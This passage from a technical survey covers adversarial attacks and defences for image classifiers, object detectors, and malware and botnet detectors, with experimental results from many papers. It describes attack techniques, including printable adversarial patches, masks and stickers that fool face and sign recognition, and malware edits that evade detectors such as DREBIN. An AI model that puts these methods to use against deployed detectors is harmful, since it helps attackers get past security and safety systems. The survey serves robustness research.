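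A sticker can change a few pixels by any amount. On a 32×32 image of a road sign, a 7×7 sticker covers 49 of the 1,024 pixels (less than 5%), but it can turn white into black, a change of 255. With $\varepsilon=8$, the resulting image is far outside the ball, so containment fails, as it did when a small ball around "film" left out "movie". Raising $\varepsilon$ to 255 would restore containment, but the ball would then include every image, including photographs of other signs, and no classifier could correctly give them all the same label. The ball also contains many images that no sticker can produce, because a sticker leaves most pixels unchanged. A guarantee for the $\varepsilon=8$ ball therefore implies almost nothing about stickers, and any benefit has to come from transfer of hardening.

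### Pixel-hardened models against eyeglasses and stickers

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested whether hardening a model against pixel perturbations also protects it from physical attacks. One attack puts a pattern on eyeglass frames, which cover 6.5% of the pixels in a photograph of a face. Another puts small stickers on a stop sign. In both cases the attacker knows the model completely and succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. The face model had to recognize ten people, and the sign model had to distinguish 16 kinds of road sign.

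They compared two defences. One was adversarial training with PGD, the step-by-step pixel attack described earlier, including a "curriculum" version that starts with a small $\varepsilon$ and keeps doubling it. The other was *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to the image many times and lets the classifier vote. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed one is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

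Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per image. A small shift of $x$ barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it barely changes the vote. If the winning class has probability $p>1/2$, no change of Euclidean length below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the answer, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With colours scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, this limit is 0.58. A 7×7-pixel sticker that shifts all three colour values of each pixel by half their range makes a change of length about 6.1, more than ten times the limit.

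The table gives the sign models' accuracy, in percent, with the best settings for each method. The attacks differ in their number of optimization steps. The last two rows show a defence, described below, that trains on rectangles.

| Model | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 98.7 | 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 25.0 |
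| Curriculum adversarial training, $\varepsilon=16$ | 97.0 | 97.5 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Randomized smoothing, $\sigma=0.25$ | 98.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| Rectangles, exhaustive search | 92.5 | 100 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| Rectangles, faster search | 95.8 | 100 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |

The test used only 40 stop signs, so each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points. Even so, both pixel defences clearly lowered the attacker's success rate, though it stayed high. Most of the other adversarially trained models did at best slightly better than the undefended one.

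The results were worse on faces. The most robust adversarially trained models recognized fewer than 40% of faces under a strong eyeglass attack and fewer than 70% in unaltered photographs. The accuracy of smoothed models fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks, and often to nearly zero under strong ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested the models against the pixel attacks used in training, to check whether the training had simply failed. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, the curriculum model with $\varepsilon=16$ still recognized 73.6% of faces, compared with 0% for the undefended model. On road signs the figures were 86.8% and 24.7%. Against changes of Euclidean length 3, a smoothed face model got 83.0% right, compared with 3.2% for the undefended model. These accuracies are upper limits, because PGD ran for only 20 steps. But going from 7 steps to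 20 lowered the curriculum model's accuracy on faces by only about two percentage points, so its resistance to pixel changes seems real, although the models needed to resist a different kind of attack.

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations can even make a model more vulnerable to patches. In another test, Wu and colleagues put a square patch at a random position on each face photograph, with a pattern optimized to make the model identify the face as one chosen person. When the patch covered 5% of the image, the undefended model was right 80.7% of the time, but the eight adversarially trained models scored between 21.8% and 57.4%. Some of the eight also did poorly on unaltered faces, but this doesn't explain the whole loss, since one model got 97.9% of the unaltered faces right and only 52.5% of the patched ones. When the patch covered 25% of the image, the adversarially trained models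 did better than the undefended one, though all of them did badly. On road signs, the best pixel-trained model beat the undefended one at every patch size. Pixel training therefore helped in some tests and hurt in others, by varying amounts. In malware detection, by contrast, training on altered feature vectors has protected detectors against working malware.

### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues noticed that eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers both cover part of the object, and that an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion must keep the covered part small. They therefore designed a relaxed set by hand, unlike later researchers who learned the allowed changes from data. In their *rectangular occlusion attack*, the attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern. Optimizing a pattern for every position would take too long, so the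 algorithm chooses the position before the pattern:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image in steps of a few pixels, and calculate the model's loss at each position.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle.

A faster version first calculates the gradient of the loss for the whole image. It then adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle and tries the grey rectangle only at the 10 or 30 positions with the highest totals. Both versions can miss the worst attack, because the best position for a grey rectangle isn't always the best position for an optimized pattern.

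The defence is ordinary adversarial training on the resulting images, with rectangles that cover about 5% of a road sign or 10% of a face. After 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, the model trained with exhaustive search still recognized 90.5% of stop signs, though training lowered its accuracy on unaltered signs of all kinds by about six points. Rectangle training also worked much better against eyeglasses than the pixel defences did. With random patches on 15% of a face photograph, one rectangle-trained model was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the undefended model. When the patch covered 25%, far more than the rectangles used in training, the trained model's accuracy fell to 24.2%.

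The model was trained against a single rectangle but became robust to the stop-sign attack, which uses several small stickers. It also withstood patterns in the shape of triangles, a circle and a heart. But when every pixel could change by up to 4 levels, the rectangle-trained face models scored between 0.4% and 3.4%, about the same as the undefended model's 1.7%.

The defence was less general than these tests suggested. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used it to retrain five face recognition systems and then attacked them with patterned face masks. Because cloth cannot hold fine detail, the pattern was a grid of only 16×8 colours, which the researchers fitted to the mask by computer. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five systems. One of these four, a system like the one Wu and colleagues had defended, stayed more than 70% accurate against eyeglasses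 and against stickers covering about 20% of the image, so a large covered area does not by itself defeat the defence. On the fifth system, rectangle training cut the success of the mask attack from 100% to 24%, but it protected much less well against eyeglasses and stickers. The defence therefore worked against different attacks in different networks, and the design of the rectangles gave no way to predict which.

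### From a drawn sticker to a printed one

The stickers, frames and masks in these experiments were all digital. Wu and colleagues drew them onto images and left out printing and changes of viewpoint. They argued that this makes the attacker stronger, so accuracy against real stickers should be at least as high as accuracy against drawn ones. Tong and colleagues make the same argument.

The argument relies on containment. If a drawn sticker can have any colours, it can reproduce whatever a camera would record from a printed one. This holds only if the two stickers have the same shape and position in the image, and changing the camera angle alters both. The lower limit also depends on finding the worst pattern, which an incomplete search may miss. Drawn stickers therefore form a second relaxed set, between the pixel ball and the physical object.

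A physical patch has to survive printing, the camera's noise, and changes of viewpoint, distance and light, as *AdvScene* (2026) explains. Attackers have two common ways to prepare for this. *Expectation over transformation* optimizes the patch's average effect over many random rotations, sizes and brightness levels, instead of its effect on one fixed image. The *non-printability score* penalizes colours that a printer cannot produce:

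$$\mathrm{NPS}(P)=\sum_{u,v}\ \min_{c\in C}\lVert p_{u,v}-c\rVert_2,$$

where $p_{u,v}$ is the colour at one point of the patch $P$ and $C$ is the set of printable colours. *AdvScene* points out that these methods produce better patches but don't solve the problem of evaluating them.

### How much of the effect survives printing

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a digital patch's effect is lost when it is printed. They tested patches on a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant against two object detectors, which find objects in an image and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with patches inserted digitally, and 0.90 with the same patches printed as stickers. The printed patches therefore had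 less than a quarter of the digital patches' effect, even with a professional printer that cost about $35,000 and a camera half a metre away. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the digital patches hid the object in two of the ten combinations of object and detector, and the printed patches hid it in none.

Printing error was one cause. On average, 99.34% of pixels differed between a digital patch and a photograph of the printed patch. That figure includes even the smallest differences, and 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanging scene taken 30 seconds apart. But the largest difference at any pixel averaged 221 levels for the printed patches and 75 for the repeated photographs, so printing added much more error than camera noise did.

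These numbers come from two attacks at their default settings, and a physical attacker can do better. Biton and colleagues repeatedly projected a pattern onto the object, photographed it and updated the pattern, so the optimization accounted for errors introduced by the projector and camera. One detector's confidence for a stop sign was 1.00 with a printed patch and 0 with the projected one. For a car, the figures were 0.96 and 0.16. The projected attack needs a stationary object with a suitable surface and a clear line of sight.

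Other printed patches have kept more of their effect. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success rates after printing and use in real scenes. Such results are hard to compare because, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), physical tests often present isolated successes or use measures that don't allow a fair comparison. Many physical tests are also small. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) found a success rate of 12.1% in simulation and an upper limit of 13.3% in a physical test with a model car. The two results are compatible, but the physical sample was too small to show whether the success rates differ. For comparison, 20 attempts with no successes would be compatible with a true success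 rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

### When the ranking changes

Several experiments show that printing can weaken some attacks more than others, enough to change their order. Digital tests can therefore misidentify the strongest attacks and the best defences, as well as exaggerate the danger.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) report the clearest reversal, in which the attack that was weaker on screen was stronger on paper. They printed images with small changes to every pixel. An image classifier got five of six unaltered images right, both on screen and on paper. After a digital PGD attack with changes of up to 4 levels, it got none right on screen but three right on paper. They then included the printer and camera in the attack. At each step they printed the image, photographed it and calculated the loss on the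 photograph, but they computed the gradient as if printing and photographing changed nothing. This approximation works because brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens it in the photograph too. After the new attack, the classifier got three images right on screen and none on paper, so the first attack's failure on paper had not shown that the classifier was safe. With only six images, the exact rates mean little, but the same reversal occurred with limits of 8 and 16 levels.

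Placement can also matter. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from a detector that viewed them from above. They tested two designs: a patch on the car's roof, and three strips on the ground around the car. They optimized both on images of a street taken from a height of 40 metres, then printed them and filmed them at the same place. The table shows how much each design reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present. The results for the printed designs are for parked cars in sunlight, the only condition in which they filmed both.

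| Test | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital | 71% | 81% |
| Printed, grey car | 75% | 57% |
| Printed, white car | 72% | 25% |

The strips outperformed the roof patch in the digital test but did worse than it on both cars. The roof patch lost none of its effect when printed here, although the digital and printed figures average the scores in slightly different ways. In a car park, however, a roof patch with a digital reduction of 88% had printed reductions of 79%, 49% and 25% on three cars, so a single correction factor for printing would fail even for one design.

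Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital comparison and again found that the strips did better, by 86% to 73%. For the physical comparison they rely on the measurements by Du and colleagues, so the evidence for the reversal still comes from two cars. They suggest that the strips work by changing the car's surroundings, and that small placement errors, changes in viewpoint or partial obstruction disturb this arrangement. A roof patch stays aligned with the car even when the car moves. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by varying only the placement.

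The digital ranking also depends on the measure. Woo and Lee report mean average precision, which reflects how well the detector finds objects and avoids false detections. An undefended detector scored 56.2% on unpatched images. The roof patch lowered this to 6.0% and the strips to 7.5%, so by this measure the roof patch was already slightly better before anyone printed it. Training the patches on simulated snow, rain and fog made them less effective at reducing confidence, but more effective at reducing average precision in every comparison. Du and colleagues used the confidence measure to choose which patches to print, so they printed only those trained without weather effects.

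The ranking of defences can also change. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that try to find and remove patches before an image reaches a person detector. In digital tests, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard had the highest average precisions, at 76.5%, 76.1% and 75.9%. LGS was next at 71.6%, and detectors without a defence averaged 30.7%. Zheng and colleagues then printed 30 patches and took 540 photographs at different distances, angles and light levels. The attacks became weaker as the camera moved away and as the light increased, while the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on.

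Defences that had done well digitally, including NAPGuard and LGS, generally did well in the photographs too. PAD was the exception, and many other methods overtook it. It still found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too, so the detector missed the people even though the attack had failed.

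## Image classifiers: perturbation sets learned by a generator or a perceptual metric

Wu and colleagues designed their rectangles by hand. This is harder for fog, blur or a change of lighting, which can alter every pixel in ways that are hard to write as a formula. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the relaxed set in two ways. The first trains a generative model, which produces images from a short list of numbers called a latent code, and lets the attacker choose any code in a bounded region. The second lets the attacker change pixels as before, but replaces the pixel ball with all images within some distance of the original under a *perceptual metric*, a measure of how different two images look to a person.

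### A generator trained on pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generator on pairs of images. Each pair consists of an original $x$ and a perturbed version $\tilde x$, such as the same photograph with added fog. Their generator is a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which has three parts:

- The encoder takes both images and outputs a normal distribution $q$ over codes $z$ that describe the change.
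- The decoder $g$ takes the original and a code, and tries to reproduce the perturbed image.
- The prior takes only the original, and predicts which codes are likely, as a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$.

Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid \tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the perturbed image accurately. The second penalizes the encoder for using codes that the prior considers unlikely, so the codes of real perturbations end up in a region that depends only on the original. The relaxed set is then

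$$R_\varepsilon(x)=\{g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\;x):\ \lVert u\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

An attacker searches over $u$ by following gradients, and adversarial training works as before, with $u$ in place of the pixel change.

Wong and Kolter wanted such a set to have two properties. The *necessary subset* property, which worst-case training needs, is approximate containment, meaning that for a real pair, some image in the set lies within a small distance $\delta$ of $\tilde x$. The *sufficient likelihood* property means that random codes from the prior, cut off at radius $\varepsilon$, give the perturbed image a high enough probability. Training on random samples needs this property because a generator might be able to produce fog but almost never do so. They proved that an autoencoder has both properties if training optimizes it well enough, though they note that autoencoders in practice may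 not reach the theoretical limit.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption, plus three kinds left out of training. The table shows accuracy in percent. The two radii for attacks in the learned set are the median and the 75th percentile for the codes of real corruptions.

| Training | Unaltered | Same corruptions | New corruptions | Attacked, radius 3.9 | Attacked, radius 10.2 |
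| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Attacks in the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on attacks in the learned set gave better results on real corruptions than training on the corrupted images. But training on random samples from the generator worked about as well, so searching for the worst case added almost nothing against these corruptions. The search clearly helped only against attacks that used the same generator as the training.

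In a second experiment, the generator learned from 1,000 scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material in each part of an image. On real changes of lighting, a model trained directly on the photographs reached 45.2% accuracy, and one trained on attacks in the learned set reached 41.7%. Under attacks of the largest radius, the first model's accuracy was 27.1% and the second's was 35.4%. The second model is therefore preferable only if the generator's worst cases resemble lighting that could occur, which the experiment did not test.

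### Testing containment with samples

Anyone can check which real inputs belong to a set defined by a formula, such as the convex hull of a few word embeddings. A learned set of fog corruptions is harder to check, because nobody has a complete list of the ways fog can change a photograph. Wong and Kolter therefore took held-out pairs of original and perturbed images and searched the learned set for the image closest to each perturbed one. The average error was 0.005 for corruptions and 0.006 for lighting.

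If this is the mean squared difference on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means that pixels are typically off by about 18 of 255 levels. Pixel attacks can defeat an undefended classifier with changes of 8 levels or fewer, so a classifier that correctly labels every image in the learned set could still mislabel the real image nearby. To rule this out, the classifier would also have to give the same label to everything within distance $\delta$ of each image in the set.

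Sampling is also limited because an attacker doesn't choose images at random. If 1,000 independent test images all lie within $\delta$ of the learned set, then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of further images from the same source lie farther away. But an attacker can look for those exceptions or use a lighting angle that no photographer tried. Tests on kinds of change absent from training, like the three new corruptions, are more informative about such an attacker, though they cover only the kinds that someone thought of.

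### Attacks on and off the data manifold

A generator can also model natural variation between images. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on a *manifold*, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. For handwritten digits, moving along it might change the slant or thickness of the strokes. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked whether adversarial attacks stay on this surface. They created a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts by known amounts.

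When ordinary PGD attacks changed the pixels, the point on the manifold closest to each attacked image was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Natural variation in the letters would never produce such images, but someone who can edit the pixels could.

Stutz and colleagues then attacked the code instead:

$$\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f(g(z+\zeta)),y\big),$$

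where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the decoder and $y$ the correct label. For handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, where they didn't know the manifold, they trained a separate generator for each class, to stop the attack from turning a 5 into a real 6. These *on-manifold* attacks were considerably harder to find. They made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

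Training on on-manifold attacks made classifiers more accurate on unaltered images, especially when there were few training images. Classifiers with fewer ordinary errors also resisted on-manifold attacks better, which led Stutz and colleagues to conclude that these attacks are ordinary errors found by a search. Training on pixel attacks improved resistance to pixel attacks, but it took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the accuracy of normal training. Among classifiers not trained on pixel attacks, lower error on unaltered images brought almost no extra resistance to pixel attacks, so on-manifold training did little to protect against attacks that can leave the manifold.

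The benefit of on-manifold training also depended on the generator. It was large for the letters, smaller for handwritten characters, and smallest for clothing, where the generator fitted the data less well. Training against the worst shift, scale, shear and rotation restored the benefit on both harder datasets, so a few hand-specified transformations worked better than a poor generator.

### Perceptual adversarial training

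Wong and Kolter's generator learns only the kinds of change in its training pairs. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aimed for a set that does not depend on examples of any attack: all changes that a person would not notice. They approximated it with a metric called LPIPS, which passes both images through an image classifier and compares the hidden states. If $\phi(x)$ collects the normalized hidden states from several layers, the distance is

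$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2.$$

The attacker still changes pixels, and the hidden states serve only to measure the change, whereas some methods for chat models perturb the hidden states directly. The strongest attack in the paper maximizes

$$L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where the second term is a penalty for exceeding the allowed distance $\varepsilon$, and the attack adjusts $\lambda$ until the result stays within it. *Perceptual adversarial training* uses a faster version.

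To check the metric, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of original and attacked images, each for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. The average distance for each type and strength of attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. Even when averages correlate this well, the metric can be wrong on individual images, and an attacker could exploit those errors. But the study included images from the perceptual attacks themselves, so widespread exploitation should have shown up in the results.

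They then tested the trained models on five held-out attacks. Two were the familiar per-pixel and Euclidean attacks. The other three altered the frequencies that JPEG stores, warped the image slightly, or shifted its colours. The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In the two perceptual rows, the distance is computed by either the model being trained or a separate network called AlexNet.

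| Training | Unaltered | Per-pixel | Euclidean | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-pixel attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Euclidean attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, own network | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
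| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

"All five" is the share of images on which no held-out attack succeeds. Perceptual training more than doubled the best score of the pixel-trained models, but its gain over Euclidean training came entirely from the warping and recolouring attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptual model was 64.5% accurate under warping, compared with 53.9% for a model trained on warping itself. But it was only 28.7% accurate under the per-pixel attack, compared with 49.0% for a model trained on that attack, and it was 13 to 15 points less accurate than pixel-trained models on unaltered images.

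The perceptual attack still defeated every model on nearly every ImageNet-100 image. Laidlaw and colleagues had matched the attacks' strengths so that people noticed them about equally often. The perceptual attack's successes are therefore not simply false alarms if an attacker can edit the image file. A model that resists all five held-out attacks on a third of the images can be vulnerable to some other inconspicuous change on almost every image. The perceptual attack was useful for comparing models, though, because on each dataset the model that resisted it best also had the highest "all five" score.

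Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every image vulnerable to Euclidean or warping attacks was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. This is weak evidence that the changes allowed in the perceptual attack include those made by the other attacks, because an attack that defeats almost every image will show that overlap whatever changes it makes. Stronger evidence is that the five kinds of attack had similar LPIPS distances but widely varying pixel distances, so a moderate limit on the perceptual distance can cover all five. That limit doesn't cover the stickers and patches of the previous section, which people can easily see.

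### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Five held-out attacks are a small sample, and the designer of a defence can choose ones that suit it. Benchmarks prevent that choice by fixing the test attacks in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used six, including simulated fog and snow. It scored each model's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy that training on the same attack achieves. Raising the per-pixel limit in training from 4 to 16 levels increased the score against per-pixel attacks from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average over the unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. Beyond some point, training for more resistance in the relaxed set weakened resistance to other attacks. Training on Euclidean attacks did better, with an average of up to 50.7 over the unforeseen attacks, and training on both per-pixel and Euclidean attacks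 reached only 50.9.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later revised the benchmark under the same title, with eight main attacks and a check for false alarms. People correctly labelled 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of unaltered ones. Their accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, for an attack that imitates a corrupted image file, so some of that attack's successes may involve images that no longer clearly show their subject.

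On a 100-class version of this benchmark, perceptual training reached an average accuracy of 26.2%, or 29.5% with an extra penalty on variation in the network's high-level features. The best pixel-trained model reached 25.0% according to the detailed results but 22.6% according to the main text, so the advantage of perceptual training alone is small. On CIFAR-10, a method that trains a generator to produce useful noise for pixel training reached 51.1%. Ordinary pixel training on a much larger set of images from a generative model did about as well, at 51.2% to 51.5%. In this case, the generative model only supplied training images, and the perturbation set was still a pixel ball.

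DINOv2, a model with no adversarial training, scored 27.7% on the full benchmark, ahead of the best adversarially trained models. That figure may be too high because the benchmark's eight attacks all use PGD. Against changes of 4 levels per pixel, DINOv2 was right 15.3% of the time under PGD but never under a stronger search.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths. They scored each model relative to a network trained on the attack being tested. Perceptually trained models had the two highest worst-case scores, but these were only 3.3 and 3.0 out of 100. Their advantage may be partly due to the choice of attacks, since one of the nine types was perceptual and so was not an unseen attack for these models. Models trained on pixel attacks had the three highest average scores, and the top one, at 67.8,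 used the noise generator. Dai and colleagues also tried perceptual training with a million generated images. It averaged 69.1, but the test used weaker pixel attacks, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

These comparisons don't settle whether perceptual training would still perform best among newer models. Two papers study other influences on robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and finds that the gains level off with more data and that careful selection matters more than volume. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies how architecture, pretraining and optimization affect robustness, including to perturbations not used in training. It also cites earlier evidence that, in networks trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions is only weakly correlated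 with robustness to natural changes in the data.

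## Malware and network traffic: altered feature vectors against working programs

Any grid of pixel values is an image, so an attacker who can edit the file can use whatever a pixel attack finds. Attacks on malware detectors are harder. Many detectors convert a program into a list of numbers, such as its file size and which system functions it calls, and then classify the list. An attacker who knows the detector can quickly compute a list that it would classify as harmless, but there may be no program that produces that list, or none that still does damage.

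### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the space of feature vectors the *feature space* and the set of actual programs, documents or other objects the *problem space*. For malware, the real input set is the set of working malware programs, the relaxed set is the set of feature vectors, and feature extraction is the map $\varphi$ from the first to the second. In general this map has no inverse. Many programs have the same features, because extraction discards most of the code, and many vectors are not the features of any program. An attacker can use gradients to trace a desired change in an image classifier's hidden features back to the pixels, but feature extraction from software usually isn't differentiable, so a malware attacker has to search for suitable edits.

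Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a real attack:

- *Available transformations*: the attacker can make only certain edits automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- *Preserved semantics*: the program must still do its malicious work. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so researchers check this with tests.
- *Plausibility*: the result must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
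- *Robustness to preprocessing*: the edits must survive any filtering before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

One earlier attack fails the last constraint because it adds entries to the file where an Android app declares its permissions, and a filter can detect permissions the app never uses. The extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* replaces this constraint with "absent artifacts".

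Edits also have unintended effects. To add the feature "calls this function", an attacker has to insert code that calls it, and that code may add other functions and permissions. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features*. If the attacker wants the change $\delta$ and the side effects are $\eta$, the detector receives $x+\delta+\eta$, which it may still classify as malware. Their attack copies working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps, it evaded both the well-known detector DREBIN and a hardened version of it, and took only minutes per app.

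If the attacker may change the feature vector without limit, the relaxed space contains every real attack, because every evasive program has a feature vector. But most feature-space attacks limit the size of the change, as pixel attacks do. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains why this limit works poorly for malware. Inserting many instructions that do nothing can move the vector a long way without affecting the malware, whereas deleting one JavaScript tag barely moves the vector but may disable the malware.

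### A traffic record that no network could produce

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Some detectors look for botnets in records of network traffic, whose features include the total number of bytes $a$, the number of connections $b$ and the bytes per connection $c$. Every genuine record satisfies $a=bc$.

Suppose a botnet makes 10 connections of 2 kilobytes each, so $(a,b,c)=(20,10,2)$, and the detector's score is

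$$s=0.1a-0.5c,$$

where a score below 0 means that the traffic passes as normal. The score is 1, so the detector catches the botnet. To lower the score fastest, a gradient attack reduces $a$ slightly and raises $c$ by five times as much. One step leads to $(19.5,10,4.5)$, which scores −0.3 and evades the detector. But 10 connections of 4.5 kilobytes carry 45 kilobytes, not 19.5, so no traffic has these features. If the attacker corrects the total, the record becomes $(45,10,4.5)$ and scores 2.25, which is more suspicious than the original.

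One realizable attack is for the botnet to send the same 20 kilobytes over four connections of 5 kilobytes each, which gives a score of −0.5. The gradient attack misses this because $b$ doesn't appear in the score, so the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. The FENCE attack handles related features by changing the one with the steepest gradient and then adjusting the others. Here it could raise $c$ to 5 and lower $b$ to 4.

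### Cheap training attacks in three domains

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which are faster to generate, protects a model against realistic attacks. A realistic attack took about 4 to 5 times as long per example as an unrealistic one for text, 8 times as long for botnet traffic, and 22,650 times as long for Windows malware (45 seconds versus 0.002 seconds). The table shows robust accuracy against realistic attacks, in percent.

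| Data and test attack | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| News, PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
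| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3 | 75.4 to 76.8 | 95.2 |

For text, the realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which both replace words with synonyms. The unrealistic one was DeepWordBug, which changes single characters, so that "poorly executed comedy" becomes "pKorly executed comedy". The models trained for one round on ordinary text and four on attacked text. Training on typos gave between 12% and 56% of the improvement from training on TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the typo training to 20 rounds, but it never matched the improvement from TextFooler.

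Anyone can type "pKorly", so these typos are realizable attacks in the sense used here. Dyrmishi and colleagues call them unrealistic because they are conspicuous. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful typo attacks, but only 7.3% of the successful TextFooler attacks. The text experiment therefore compares two kinds of realizable attack and doesn't show what happens when a model trains on impossible inputs.

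In the botnet experiment, the unrealistic attack was PGD, the gradient attack from earlier sections. None of its vectors satisfied the known constraints on traffic features. Training on them still stopped every FENCE attack in the test, though the paper's closing discussion gives 99.70% instead of 100%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic less than training on FENCE did.

The result is striking, but only the Neris detector was completely vulnerable to begin with. The Rbot detector performed poorly even without an attack. It ranked a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one only 64% of the time (its area under the ROC curve), where guessing would give 50%. FENCE is also a constrained feature-space attack. Its design should guarantee that traffic matching the altered features exists, but Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test an attack that alters botnet traffic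 directly because they knew of none.

For Windows malware, the test attack was AIMED, which edits the program file, runs the result in a *sandbox* (an isolated machine) to check that it still works, and keeps the most promising variants for further editing. Training used altered feature vectors from three other attacks. PGD ignored all constraints. MoEvA2, which also evolves variants, respected known ones, such as the rule that a program cannot import more individual functions than its total count of imports. The third attack was MoEvA2 without the constraints. None of the three gave noticeable protection, even when the vectors satisfied the known constraints, and raising the number of training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Satisfying the constraints also removed most of the time saving, because MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example.

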